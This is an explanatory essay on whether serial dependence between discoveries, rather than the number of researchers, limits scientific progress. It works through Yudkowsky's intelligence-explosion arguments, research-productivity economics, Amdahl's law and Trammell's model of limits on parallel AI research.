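# Serial causal depth as the bottleneck on scientific progress

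## Yudkowsky's argument about serial depth

Serial causal depth is the number of events in a process that must happen one after another because each depends on the one before. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the phrase in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) as a more descriptive name for "time" as an economic resource. He was puzzled that the number of scientists had grown enormously while the pace of real discovery seemed to have stayed roughly level. One possible explanation is that discoveries may have to wait for one another. If so, adding researchers can't speed up discovery much, but a mind that gets through each step faster might.

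### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

The larger subject of the 2013 report is what the statistician I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine, one far better than any human at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. It could build a still better successor, which could do the same again. Yudkowsky turned this into a question about returns on investment. If an AI system uses its cognitive work to make its mind larger, faster or better designed, and the improved mind then does more cognitive work, does the process die out or grow explosively?

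He illustrated the question with a nuclear pile, whose behavior depends on a number k, roughly how many neutrons each neutron produces in the next round. If k is below 1, the reaction fades. Enrico Fermi's 1942 pile reached a k of 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. Nobody knows the corresponding number for AI. If each round of reinvestment brings only logarithmic returns, the gains converge quickly and life goes on much as before. A k slightly above 1 would gradually raise the growth rate of the whole economy, and a k far above 1 would let a single system get far ahead of everyone else.

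Part of this argument came out of an online debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008. The book of their debate reprints the report as its last chapter. Hanson pictured a society of "ems", software emulations of scanned human brains, in which anyone with computers could get skilled workers almost at once by copying ems. Yudkowsky thought that copying missed nearly everything interesting. He informally ranked the ways to use a fixed amount of computing power: more minds help least, larger or faster minds help more, and better-designed minds help most. He put speed above quantity partly because a fast processor can simulate several slow ones by taking their work in turn, while several slow ones can't always do the work of a fast one.

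### What serial depth measures

Section 3.3 of the report opens by comparing the early twenty-first century with the eleventh, when today's abilities would have looked like magic. Yudkowsky attributes the difference mostly to time, because a long series of inventions had to wait for earlier ones. Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity and told them about it, and the jet plane could not be invented at the same time as the internal combustion engine. He allows for a little genetic change in people over those centuries, but treats it as a small caveat.

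Yudkowsky used Intel as a present-day example. Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research, so doubling its researchers would have been hard but possible. Yet it had not done so to release new generations of chips twice as fast. He inferred that Intel expected its largest returns from discoveries that must come after the current ones. In a flat search space, by contrast, every discovery is one step away, and twice as many researchers would make the same discoveries in half the time. Yudkowsky's inference is loose because Intel may have had other reasons not to expand its research. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might rationally wait for discoveries from outside the company, and Yudkowsky noted elsewhere in his report that Intel may have paced its research to what the industry expected.

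He gives no formula for serial depth, but the usual accounting for parallel computation captures the idea. Let a project contain W steps of thought in total, let D be the length of its longest chain of dependent steps, and let N workers each take a time τ over one step. The project then takes at least as long as the larger of two quantities:

T ≥ max(W·τ / N, D·τ)

Suppose a project has 10,000 steps that each take one worker a day, and the longest chain of dependent steps is 1,000 steps long. One worker needs 10,000 days. Ten workers need at least 1,000 days, and so do a hundred, because the steps in the chain must be done in order. If the ten workers think twice as fast, the minimum drops to 500 days.

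W is total labour, N is the number of minds, and τ shrinks as thinking speed rises. A more capable mind may also find a route with fewer steps, which reduces W or D. Calendar time is often a poor guide to depth. Yudkowsky guessed that the sixteen years between his 1997 and 2013 views held perhaps twenty days of serially sequenced thought, and maybe much less.

The human brain is an extreme case of great width and little depth. Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, describe what neuroscientists call the hundred-step rule. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron needs a few milliseconds for its basic operation, so the brain must do these tasks in about a hundred steps, where the best AI programs of the day needed millions. The visual cortex has billions of neurons, so recognising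 a face can involve billions of operations, but only about a hundred can happen in sequence. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, applies the rule to "simple behaviours". It limits what a person can do in half a second, but a scientist who thinks for a year can carry out many more steps in sequence.

Computers, by contrast, can perform a great many steps in sequence very quickly. By Yudkowsky's estimate, if humans had talked without pause for 150,000 years, one utterance every five seconds, the longest conversation would have run to about 10^12 statements. A 2013 processor performs about 10^14 programmable events, one after another, in a day. He conceded that one such event may be no more than a multiplication, and the comparison does overstate the computer's advantage. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that a clock tick is too short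 for any useful computation. An Nvidia A100 chip can access even its small L1 memory cache only about once every 30 ticks, and a thought would take many more. Fast hardware also doesn't give every AI program great serial depth. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) argues that highly parallel architectures, including the transformers behind most language models, cannot efficiently solve some problems that require long sequential computation.

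### Why science might not scale with scientists

In Section 3.4, Yudkowsky writes that human science scales "ludicrously poorly" as scientists are added, and he thinks this is a major reason why the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. Real progress per year seems to him roughly constant, to within a small factor. He admits to an "overwhelmingly distant grasp" of most of the fields he is judging, but argues that even so, a complete halt or a truly exponential speedup would be hard to miss.

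He then goes through possible explanations, in order of how charitable they are to scientists. The most charitable is that problems get harder while fields add people, and the two trends roughly cancel. He objects that this would be a coincidence. Intel plans centrally and might hire at just the pace needed to maintain its usual growth, but a scientific field takes whatever money it can get from reluctant funders, and he does not see what would keep the two trends in balance.

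Yudkowsky's second explanation is serial depth, which he calls "moderately charitable". On this account, important discoveries build on other discoveries, and once researchers have saturated the best parts of the local search field, little can make those discoveries come sooner. The explanation is charitable to science as a whole, which would be moving about as fast as human scientists can move it, but not to the funders, who would be paying many scientists with "nothing to do".

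The remaining explanations blame people and institutions. Max Planck remarked that a new truth wins when its opponents die, and waiting for a generation to retire is a serial delay that hiring more people cannot shorten. But the delay comes from stubbornness and ageing brains, so minds without those would not have this delay. Another candidate is what Yudkowsky privately called the hero theory, which holds that an organisation has room for one to five people who are allowed to be important, and that everyone else senses the places are taken. He found its mechanism "not overwhelmingly plausible". Or perhaps universities know how to produce PhDs and papers but not scientists, whose craft is passed down through rare lineages of tacit experts.

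Yudkowsky says twice that the sociology of science isn't really his field, but he concludes that the most plausible explanations, which are not the most charitable ones, revolve around the human scientific bureaucracy and process. He is blunter in an earlier footnote, where he suspects that social factors dilute the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. When he announced the paper online in *New report*, one commenter replied that the most charitable explanation looked the likeliest, because thousands of people at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, may work for twenty years towards a single paper, on things no small team could do.

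### The strong argument, premise by premise

The material in Sections 3.3 and 3.4 supports a stronger argument than the one Yudkowsky makes. He does not state it in this form, but it would go as follows.

1. Important discoveries depend on earlier discoveries.
2. So extra researchers, working at the same time, add little.
3. Human thought sets the pace of each step, more than instruments do.
4. Machines can take the steps faster.

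It would follow that faster AI could speed science up sharply, even where more minds could not.

Yudkowsky asserts a soft form of the first premise in section 3.3, where he says that the discoveries since the eleventh century came in sequence and would have been significantly more difficult to make in parallel. The second premise combines two claims. In section 3.4 he asserts that extra researchers have added little, but he only considers the serial nature of discovery as an explanation, and ranks it below institutional failure. The inference also needs support, because a field can contain very long chains of discoveries and still have room for many researchers. If a thousand open questions each start a long chain, a thousand researchers all have useful work. Yudkowsky fills this gap with his phrase about saturating the local search field, which means that good people are already working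 on the good questions open at any one moment. Whether they are is a separate factual question that the long history of dependent inventions doesn't settle.

Yudkowsky argues both sides of the third premise through much of section 3.3. He ends up accepting it for most fields, with particle physics and astronomy as exceptions, because he reasons that laboratories that close at night must be waiting on people. But he also thinks it very plausible that a fast AI would spend some time waiting on slow sensors and manipulators.

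For the fourth premise, Yudkowsky gives no date. He writes in section 3.3 that some sort of "incredibly fast thinking" is likely to arrive at some point, but that it is hard to guess at what stage of an AI's growth. The first advanced AI might be slow even while running on a large share of the world's computers. His physical argument for eventual speed is in section 2.1. Neurons fire between 2 and 200 times a second, and signals travel along them at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so internal thinking could in principle run at least a million times faster. At that rate, a year of thought would take 31 seconds.

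The same section has a calculation that comes close to the strong conclusion. Moore's law, in its popular form, is the trend for computing speed to double every eighteen months. Human researchers of constant speed produced that trend. Now put the researchers on the computers they design. The first doubling takes 18 months, the next takes 9, the next 4.5, and the total never exceeds 36. In continuous form, let s be the time the researchers have experienced and t the time on the calendar. If computer speed grows as e^s, and the researchers live at the speed of their computers, then

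ds/dt = e^s, so s = −ln(c − t), and speed = 1/(c − t),

where c is a constant that depends on the starting point. Speed goes to infinity at the finite date t = c. Yudkowsky does not offer this as a forecast. He calls it the "fully-as-naive" counterpart of simply extending Moore's law, and draws only the qualitative lesson that faster engineers should make faster progress. The calculation also assumes premise 3, since it leaves no time for building a factory or testing a chip.

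### Why he stops short of it

At seventeen, Yudkowsky was asking what happens when computers do the research and computing speeds double every eighteen months. By 2013 he had changed his mind. He closes section 3.3 by saying that it "doesn't seem very probable" that returns on hardware speed will be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion. He reasons that the serial speed of processors had hardly risen since 2004, and that an AI improving itself would spread onto existing machines rather than wait years for new chips. His main reason is that he expected better algorithms to matter more. He remarks that the dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons, and that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences.

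Yudkowsky's doubt is about hardware, however, and thinking speed can rise without faster chips. He found it extremely plausible that a human-designed AI would start with far more serial steps in each thought than it needed, so better algorithms could greatly increase its effective speed, though perhaps only once. He rejects the strong argument as an account of what would drive an intelligence explosion, but in section 3.11 he still counts speed among the things that might deliver almost any capability, describing it as more of what separates the eleventh century from the twenty-first.

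### Speed and copies

In section 3.4, Yudkowsky observes that both charitable explanations imply that AIs expanding onto new hardware could not scale much better than human scientists working in parallel, because the humans are already about as efficient as a group can reasonably be. If problems are getting harder, a million copies of an AI researcher face the same hard problems as a million people. If discoveries are serial, most of the copies will be idle for the same reason that most of the people are. Anyone attracted to the strong argument has to address this implication.

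The two explanations differ on how much speed helps. If the problem is difficulty, a mind that thinks ten times as fast supplies ten times the labour, which helps about as much as ten minds would. If the problem is serial depth, the faster mind finishes every step in the chain sooner, which ten minds at normal speed can't do. Serial depth therefore can't support a forecast in which AI transforms science mainly by running in enormous numbers. This objection is weaker if extra hardware can also make a single mind faster, as Yudkowsky thought it could to some degree. Otherwise, limits on parallel work hold back AI researchers too. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes one outcome in which automating research raises the growth rate without ever causing runaway acceleration.

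Yudkowsky prefers to blame bureaucracy, status and slow communication for how little extra scientists add. If he is right, a single AI spread over more hardware might avoid these problems. It could copy a skill or a half-finished line of thought directly from one part of itself to another, which the thousands of people who lost an online chess match to Garry Kasparov could not do. Yudkowsky's case for AI outpacing human science thus relies on the failings of human groups, and it would be weaker if serial depth were the real reason science scales so badly.

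## Growing numbers of scientists and the pace of discovery

Yudkowsky gave no figures for his impression that adding scientists does little for science. Economists have since measured something close to it, and their results broadly match the pattern he described but don't establish its cause.

### Research effort and growth

The best-known figures come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a relation common to many models of economic growth:

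growth rate = research productivity × effective number of researchers

Research productivity here means the percentage rate at which a technology improves, divided by the number of researchers working on it. Bloom and colleagues calculated it for the US economy as a whole and for a range of industries, products and firms. They estimated the "effective" number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of skilled workers.

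Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* summarises the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, though it disputes that conclusion. US research effort has grown about twentyfold since the 1930s, while productivity growth (the part of economic growth that doesn't come from more labour or capital) has slowed. Research productivity must therefore have fallen by more than a factor of twenty. Similarly, yields of the major US crops grew at a steady 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while the research effort behind them increased between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop. Boeing and Hünermund extended the result beyond the US in a 2020 follow-up, cited by the blog Nintil, and Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews complementary evidence from other papers.

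The Moore's law result bears most directly on Yudkowsky's argument. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, or about 35% growth a year, continuously compounded. The number of researchers needed to sustain that rate rose by a factor of 18. Yudkowsky had asked why Intel didn't double its researchers to release chips twice as fast. The industry doubled its research effort about four times over those four decades, and the pace stayed the same.

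This fits his suspicion that adding researchers doesn't speed up progress. But if chipmaking were purely serial, with each discovery depending on the one before and little for the extra researchers to do, it's hard to see why companies would have paid for 18 times as many. Rivalry might be part of the answer, since each company wants to reach the next step first even if the industry as a whole gains little from the race. The simpler explanation is that the later steps took more work.

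### What counts as constant progress

All of these results measure progress in percentages, and that choice strongly affects the conclusion. A density that doubles every two years for 43 years ends up about three million times higher. The yearly gain in transistors per unit of area also grew about three millionfold, while research effort grew only 18-fold. Measured by transistors added per unit of area, each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed far more than a researcher in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on a draft of the Bloom paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark for "harder".

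Economists have a reason to measure progress in percentages. US income per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for well over a century, through wars and depressions, and an influential model by the economist Paul Romer implied that more researchers should have raised that percentage. But scientific progress itself has no natural unit. When Yudkowsky compared the changes between 1930 and 1970 with those between 1970 and 2010, he didn't say whether equal progress would mean equal steps or equal percentages.

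The same ambiguity runs through a 2017 exchange between François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, and Yudkowsky. Chollet published an essay arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible, partly on the grounds that scientific progress is "measurably linear". He wrote that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, that mathematics was moving no faster than in 1920, and that medicine had improved linearly for decades. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but attributed the pace to "human bureaucracies shooting themselves in the foot", which he wouldn't expect inside a single unified agent. He also allowed that physicists might be running out of things to find.

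He did not accept linear progress as a general rule. He thought it an odd description of the past 10,000 years and pointed out that world GDP grows exponentially. He and Chollet were partly talking about different quantities, since Chollet's remarks were about knowledge in particular fields, and GDP measures what an economy makes with knowledge, labour and capital together. Linear progress is also a much more pessimistic claim than the one in Bloom and colleagues, because it means that percentage growth keeps falling toward zero. Something that goes from 100 to 110 to 120 grows by 10% and then by about 9%.

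### The research equation

Economists usually write the relation between researchers and progress in a form that separates the effect of numbers from the effect of difficulty:

growth rate of A = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, S is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, measures how much additional researchers contribute when working at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only about 41% if λ is 0.5. The exponent β measures diminishing returns to ideas. If β is 0, as in Romer's model, a team of fixed size can keep technology growing at the same percentage rate forever. If β is positive, the growth rate the same team can achieve falls as A rises.

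Multiplying both sides by A gives progress in absolute terms:

dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^(1−β)

For a team of fixed size, the absolute steps stay constant if β is exactly 1, shrink if β is above 1, and grow if it is below 1. So when β is between 0 and 1, ideas get harder to find in percentage terms even as they get easier to find in absolute terms.

Now suppose that research effort grows at a constant rate n, and technology at a constant rate g. Taking logarithms of the research equation gives

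ln g = ln θ + λ·ln S − β·ln A

Since g isn't changing, the right-hand side can't be changing either. Over time ln S rises at the rate n and ln A at the rate g, so

λn = βg, or g = (λ/β)·n

In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) states the same result in words: the long-run growth rate is the degree of increasing returns times the growth rate of research effort. The degree of increasing returns corresponds to λ/β in this notation.

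This result weakens Yudkowsky's objection that it would be a strange coincidence if problems got harder at just the rate at which fields added people. In the research equation, difficulty depends on how much researchers have already found, not on the date. If a field grows faster than (λ/β)·n, it uses up its easier problems faster than it can hire, and growth slows. If it grows more slowly than that, hiring outpaces difficulty and growth picks up. The two trends eventually balance without anyone planning it, as long as research effort keeps growing at a steady rate. The adjustment can take decades, though, and it leads to a steady percentage growth rate, so it would not explain a linear trend.

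### Two readings of the same growth rate

Steady growth reveals only the ratio of λ to β. If research effort grows by 4% a year and technology by 1%, β must be four times λ, but many pairs of values satisfy that condition.

One such pair is λ = 1 and β = 4, where researchers don't get in each other's way at all and the whole shortfall comes from problems getting harder. Another is λ = 0.25 and β = 1, where problems get harder much more slowly but extra researchers working in parallel add very little. In both cases, keeping growth at 1% while technology doubles takes sixteen times as many researchers, so the two histories would look identical.

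They would respond very differently to a sudden change:

| | λ = 1, β = 4 | λ = 0.25, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth when research effort grows 4% a year | 1% | 1% |
| Growth just after the number of researchers doubles overnight | 2% | about 1.2% |
| Growth after technology doubles with no new researchers | about 0.06% | 0.5% |

Bloom and colleagues document that it takes more researchers to sustain the same growth, which could result from diminishing returns, limits on parallel work, or both. The standard calculation sets λ to 1, which assumes no limits on parallel work, and attributes the whole effect to diminishing returns, measured by β. For Moore's law, research effort grew by about 7% a year and density by 35%, which gives a β of 0.2. Each doubling of density took only about 15% more researchers than the last, but more than twenty doublings produced an 18-fold rise in research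 effort. With a λ of 0.5, the same data would give a β of 0.1.

A large enough jump in research effort would in principle separate the two readings, but research effort has mostly grown gradually, and wars, regulation and recessions affect growth too. The extreme version of Yudkowsky's impression, in which science advances with time regardless of the number of scientists, corresponds to λ = 0. The aggregate record can be explained without assuming λ = 0, but it doesn't rule out a λ well below 1.

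### Counting ideas directly

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the assumption behind both readings that slow growth reflects something about research. They argue that Bloom and colleagues infer the flow of ideas from economic growth, which assumes that ideas turn into growth one for one. Anything else that slows growth, such as regulation or a lack of competition, then looks like a shortage of ideas. Fort and colleagues also object that the method can fit any history, because the analyst can pick a new β for each period and each industry.

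Asterisk uses seeds to illustrate the problem. Agricultural researchers might keep developing better varieties that farmers never buy, perhaps because the farmers haven't heard of them or because switching is risky. Crop yields would stagnate, and an economist looking only at yields would conclude that the researchers had run out of ideas.

Fort and colleagues linked US patents to census records covering nearly all private US employers from 1977 to 2021, which let them study the step from research spending to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. They found the familiar pattern of research spending rising about threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Among publicly traded companies alone, which many earlier studies relied on, the ratio ended slightly below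 where it started.

Many trivial patents could produce the same result, so they also counted "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. Breakthroughs per research dollar rose sharply during the personal computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended higher than they started.

The link from patents to growth didn't weaken either. In the earliest period, companies whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster tended to have sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. From 2012 to 2017, the figure was 3.7 points. The decline was in the growth common to all companies after accounting for these factors. Asterisk attributes this decline to markets, citing evidence that less productive companies have been gaining market share from more productive ones.

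This is good evidence that growth figures are a poor stand-in for discovery, but weaker evidence that ideas haven't become harder to find in the sense that Bloom and colleagues meant. Patents per dollar measures the number of new ideas for a given effort, while Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as percentage growth for a given effort. With β between 0 and 1, patents per dollar should rise while research productivity falls. Fort and colleagues find that the total stock of patents has grown at an increasing rate since the 1970s, with large swings. But research spending tripled over the period, so the stock's growth rate would also have had to triple for percentage growth per dollar to hold steady.

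Some of their own results also count against them. They ran 18 versions of a test for whether companies' average patenting declined after allowing for changes in research inputs. Only two showed a clear and lasting decline, but one of those was the most obvious version, which compares patents granted with research spending. Patents are also an imperfect record of ideas, because companies keep some inventions secret, the patent office changes its practices, and much basic science is never patented.

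Fort and colleagues' most useful estimate for the question of parallel research is probably the elasticity of patents to research spending. In the late 1970s, a company that raised its research spending by 10% got about 2.5% more patents. By the 2010s it got about 4.6% more. On these figures, doubling a company's research in the later period would have brought about 40% more patents. This elasticity isn't quite the same as λ, though it resembles a λ of roughly one half, because λ describes all research together, and one company's extra work may help other companies or duplicate theirs. Fort and colleagues also don't claim that the spending caused the patents. Still, the estimates are well below 1, and they rose over four decades, whereas one would expect them to fall if companies were increasingly short of useful work for extra researchers.

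### Institutions as a reason for poor scaling

Even a reliable estimate of λ wouldn't show why it was low. Serial dependence would lower it, but so would duplication, as when two laboratories race to the same result and one adds nothing. Institutions that ignore good work or steer newcomers toward stale problems would also lower it, and Yudkowsky preferred this explanation in both 2013 and 2017.

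Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin tested part of it in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), whose title echoes Planck's remark about opponents dying off. They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research with the fields of similar scientists who lived. After a death, the scientist's former collaborators published much less in the field, while people who had never worked with the scientist published about 8% more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

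So a dominant figure can keep outsiders away, apparently often without meaning to. But the effect is small next to a twentyfold rise in research effort. The outsiders' extra papers also partly replaced those the collaborators no longer wrote, so the field's total output rose by less than 8%, if at all. The study shows that who leads a field affects who enters it and what they work on. It doesn't measure how much faster biology would move without stars, and it covers only the life sciences.

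In *Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* (2021), Johan Chu and James Evans analysed about 90 million papers in 241 subjects to see what changed as a field published more papers each year. In larger fields, a greater share of citations went to papers that were already highly cited. In electrical and electronic engineering, for example, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. The list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to displace older work. Chu and Evans suggest that readers faced with too many papers fall back on well-known ones, so promising new ideas never get enough attention.

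If that is right, adding scientists can slow a field down for a reason unrelated to discoveries depending on one another. But citations measure attention, and a field can make discoveries while its members keep citing the classics. Large fields also tend to be mature. If a field had already found its most important ideas, its newer papers would displace less earlier work and its old papers would remain the most cited, even if no one was overloaded. It is therefore hard to separate the effects of bad institutions from those of diminishing returns using this study, as it is with the growth data.

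Chollet argued in 2017 for a further cause, which spans these categories: as knowledge expands, scientists must train longer and work in narrower fields. Fort and colleagues cite a 2009 finding by the economist Benjamin Jones that as knowledge accumulates, inventors are older at their first invention and work in larger teams. Study is a serial delay because students have to learn the old results before adding to them, and hiring more students doesn't shorten anyone's education. Yudkowsky replied to Chollet that this delay comes from human brains, which can't hold everything and have to start from scratch with each birth.

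## How far research can be divided among parallel workers

Research can take a lot of work without being serial. Testing a million chemicals as possible drugs is an enormous job, but a thousand laboratories could test a thousand chemicals each. A proof in which each of five steps suggests the next is a much smaller job, but a second mathematician might not speed it up at all. The exponent λ in the research equation summarises how much additional researchers contribute, but it doesn't identify what limits their contribution.

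### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the part of a job nobody can split limits the benefit of adding processors. Let p be the share of the work that N workers can divide among themselves, measured by how long it would take one worker. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

If a tenth of the work is serial, ten workers finish about 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred workers 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. No number of workers can give more than a tenfold speedup, because the serial tenth still takes the same amount of time.

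The earlier example of a project with 10,000 steps and a longest chain of 1,000 has the same tenfold limit on speedup. But ten workers might reach that limit if nine of them can do other steps while the tenth works through the chain. Amdahl's formula describes the slower case, where the other nine wait until the chain is finished.

The formula also holds the size of the job fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors usually take on bigger jobs. If a job on a hundred processors spends a tenth of its running time on the serial part and keeps all hundred busy for the rest, they do about 90 times as much work as one processor would in that time. Science often grows this way, since new researchers can open new questions instead of joining work on old ones. A field might therefore publish far more results each year while its longest chain of dependent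 results grows no faster than before.

Nobody has measured p for science as a whole, and it surely differs between fields. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) uses a related idea to model how much AI could accelerate a given field. The speedup depends on the share of research tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

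### Dependence, experiments and coordination

People often conflate three limits on parallel research: the logical dependence of later discoveries on earlier ones, the time that experiments take, and the effort of coordinating workers.

Experiments can delay research even when everyone knows what to do next. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, give the example of training runs for AI models, which can take three months or more. They add that there is no direct evidence on how far such processes limit progress, and that developers can partly avoid the wait by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training run.

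A laboratory with more equipment can sometimes finish sooner by running experiments in parallel, but the number of experiments required grows quickly with the number of choices it has to make. Suppose it has to settle four yes-or-no design choices, each experiment takes three months, and the best answer to each choice depends on the earlier ones. Working in sequence takes four experiments and a year. The laboratory could instead test all 16 combinations at once and finish in three months. But with twenty choices, it would need about a million simultaneous experiments instead of twenty in sequence.

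The effort of coordinating research comes more from the workers than from the subject. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to talk, and a hundred people form 4,950. Workers can also unknowingly duplicate each other's work. Gans and Gius (2026), in *More Paths or More Contrast?*, analyse research paths that share an underlying uncertainty. For example, if ten teams develop drugs against the same protein, and the protein turns out to have nothing to do with the disease, all ten fail. They find conditions under which testing exactly two sharply contrasting paths is better than testing one path deeply or testing a broader set.

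### Trammell's ceiling on parallel effort

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that the usual growth models leave out an important limit on parallel research. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) summarises the argument of his paper *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*.

A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but a research team that does everything twice ends up with two copies of the same blueprint, which are worth no more than one. Extra researchers only help if they can split a project into different tasks, work on them at the same time, and combine the results.

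Standard models allow for some of this, since λ can be below 1. But in these models each doubling of researchers raises the rate of progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds this implausible, and asks readers to imagine a factory that makes robots. No matter how many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't double its productivity in the next ten minutes. The engineers have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Yet the research equation implies that a large enough team could do it. If the existing team would need a year and λ is 0.5, a team about 2.8 billion times as large would need only ten minutes.

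Trammell therefore adds a second input, "parallelization technology", which is whatever allows researchers to divide, coordinate and recombine their work. An accurate simulator of the production line would count, because engineers could use it to test many changes at once. So would software that organises a team of AI agents. Effective research effort is then the scarcer of the two inputs:

effective effort = min(S, P)

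S is raw research effort, and P is the most effort that current technology can put to use. While S is below P, adding researchers speeds up research. Once S passes P, adding more has no effect until P rises.

Trammell thinks S has usually been the scarcer input so far, which would explain why economists could ignore P. Automating AI research could change that, because better software would let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would improve the software further. S might then grow much faster than it ever has.

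The outcome then depends on how fast P grows. If P grows at least as fast as S, the standard forecast holds. If P grows more slowly than S but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still occurs, but it is slower. If P grows only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

A simplified version using the research equation shows roughly where the boundaries are. Suppose that S rises in proportion to technology A once AI does all the research, and that P rises as A^φ. When P is the scarcer input, the growth rate of technology is proportional to A^(λφ − β). It accelerates if φ is greater than β/λ, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if φ is smaller. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the boundary is at φ = 0.5:

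| How fast P grows | Growth rate after technology improves 16-fold (1 = at the start) |
|---|---|
| As fast as S (φ = 1) | 2 |
| Three quarters as fast (φ = 0.75) | about 1.4 |
| Half as fast (φ = 0.5) | 1 |

*What if automating AI R&D*, written by Chan and colleagues two months after Trammell's work, mentions that extra researchers may struggle to parallelize valuable work. Two of the report's authors, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, had earlier published a model of the intelligence explosion with no ceiling on parallel work. But the report's main calculation relies on a quantity r, which corresponds to λ/β, and on estimates by Ho and Whitfill that put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. In the simplified version above, progress would accelerate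 only if P grew at more than 53% to 83% of the rate of AI software, depending on r, and nobody knows whether it would.

An AI company also couldn't avoid the problem by running every possible experiment at once. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion parameters, each a single bit, has 2^(10 trillion) possible versions. Storing them all with today's technology would require a device so big that light would take many times the age of the universe to cross it.

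Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with everything the old ones know, without years of education, and they can share code and experiment logs. This might produce a large one-time jump in P. But copies of one model tend to share biases. He suggests that quantum mechanics might have advanced more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein working alongside Niels Bohr.

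His model shows that a ceiling could matter, but not how high it is. He proposes measuring it with the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible on eight GPUs. Researchers could give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same amount of time to improve the training method, and see when extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in the way. Larger groups would also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the experiment would have to separate the two effects, perhaps by comparing a hundred agents working for one day with one agent working for a hundred days, which is the same total effort.

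Trammell's paper also suggests looking at the contest's history. The record time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 3 minutes by January 2025, and later to 2 minutes 20 seconds, through the long series of changes listed in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. If each change helps regardless of the others, different people could have found them all at the same time, but if some only work once others are in place, people probably had to find them in order. The evaluation group METR (2026) estimates that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. This estimate helps measure how hard the next improvement is, but doesn't show whether ten teams could find ten improvements at once.

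### Whether insight is serial

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, goes further than Trammell and holds that insight is "fundamentally serial", so that adding AI agents doesn't produce it any faster. Most of the paper, however, is about something else. Liang models a person who directs AI agents through a task made up of E decisions. A fraction ν of these are novel, which means that the agents can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify those decisions, and also has to check the agents' work, correct errors and break the task into pieces. Human effort H is then

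H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d)·E

where the three c terms are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and breaking up the task. Twice the task takes twice the human effort. Better agents reduce the constants, but H stays proportional to E unless all four constants fall to zero.

Liang acknowledges that this result follows from the assumptions and that the simulations only work out what those assumptions imply. Even if the equation is right, it describes how much human effort a task needs, not the order in which people must supply it. Liang assumes that the decisions are roughly independent, in which case several people could make them at once. The paper's own model of a team divides the work by the number of people and adds coordination time for each person, so with the best team size, the time needed grows only with the square root of E.

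Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has forecast that AI could compress a century of biological progress into five to ten years. In discussing this forecast, Liang supposes that about 90% of scientific labour is routine and 10% is a serial chain of insights, and uses Amdahl's law to calculate a maximum speed-up of about ten. The 10% is an illustrative figure, not a measurement. With that share, a century of progress would still take about ten years at best. Doing it in five would require a serial share of 5% or less.

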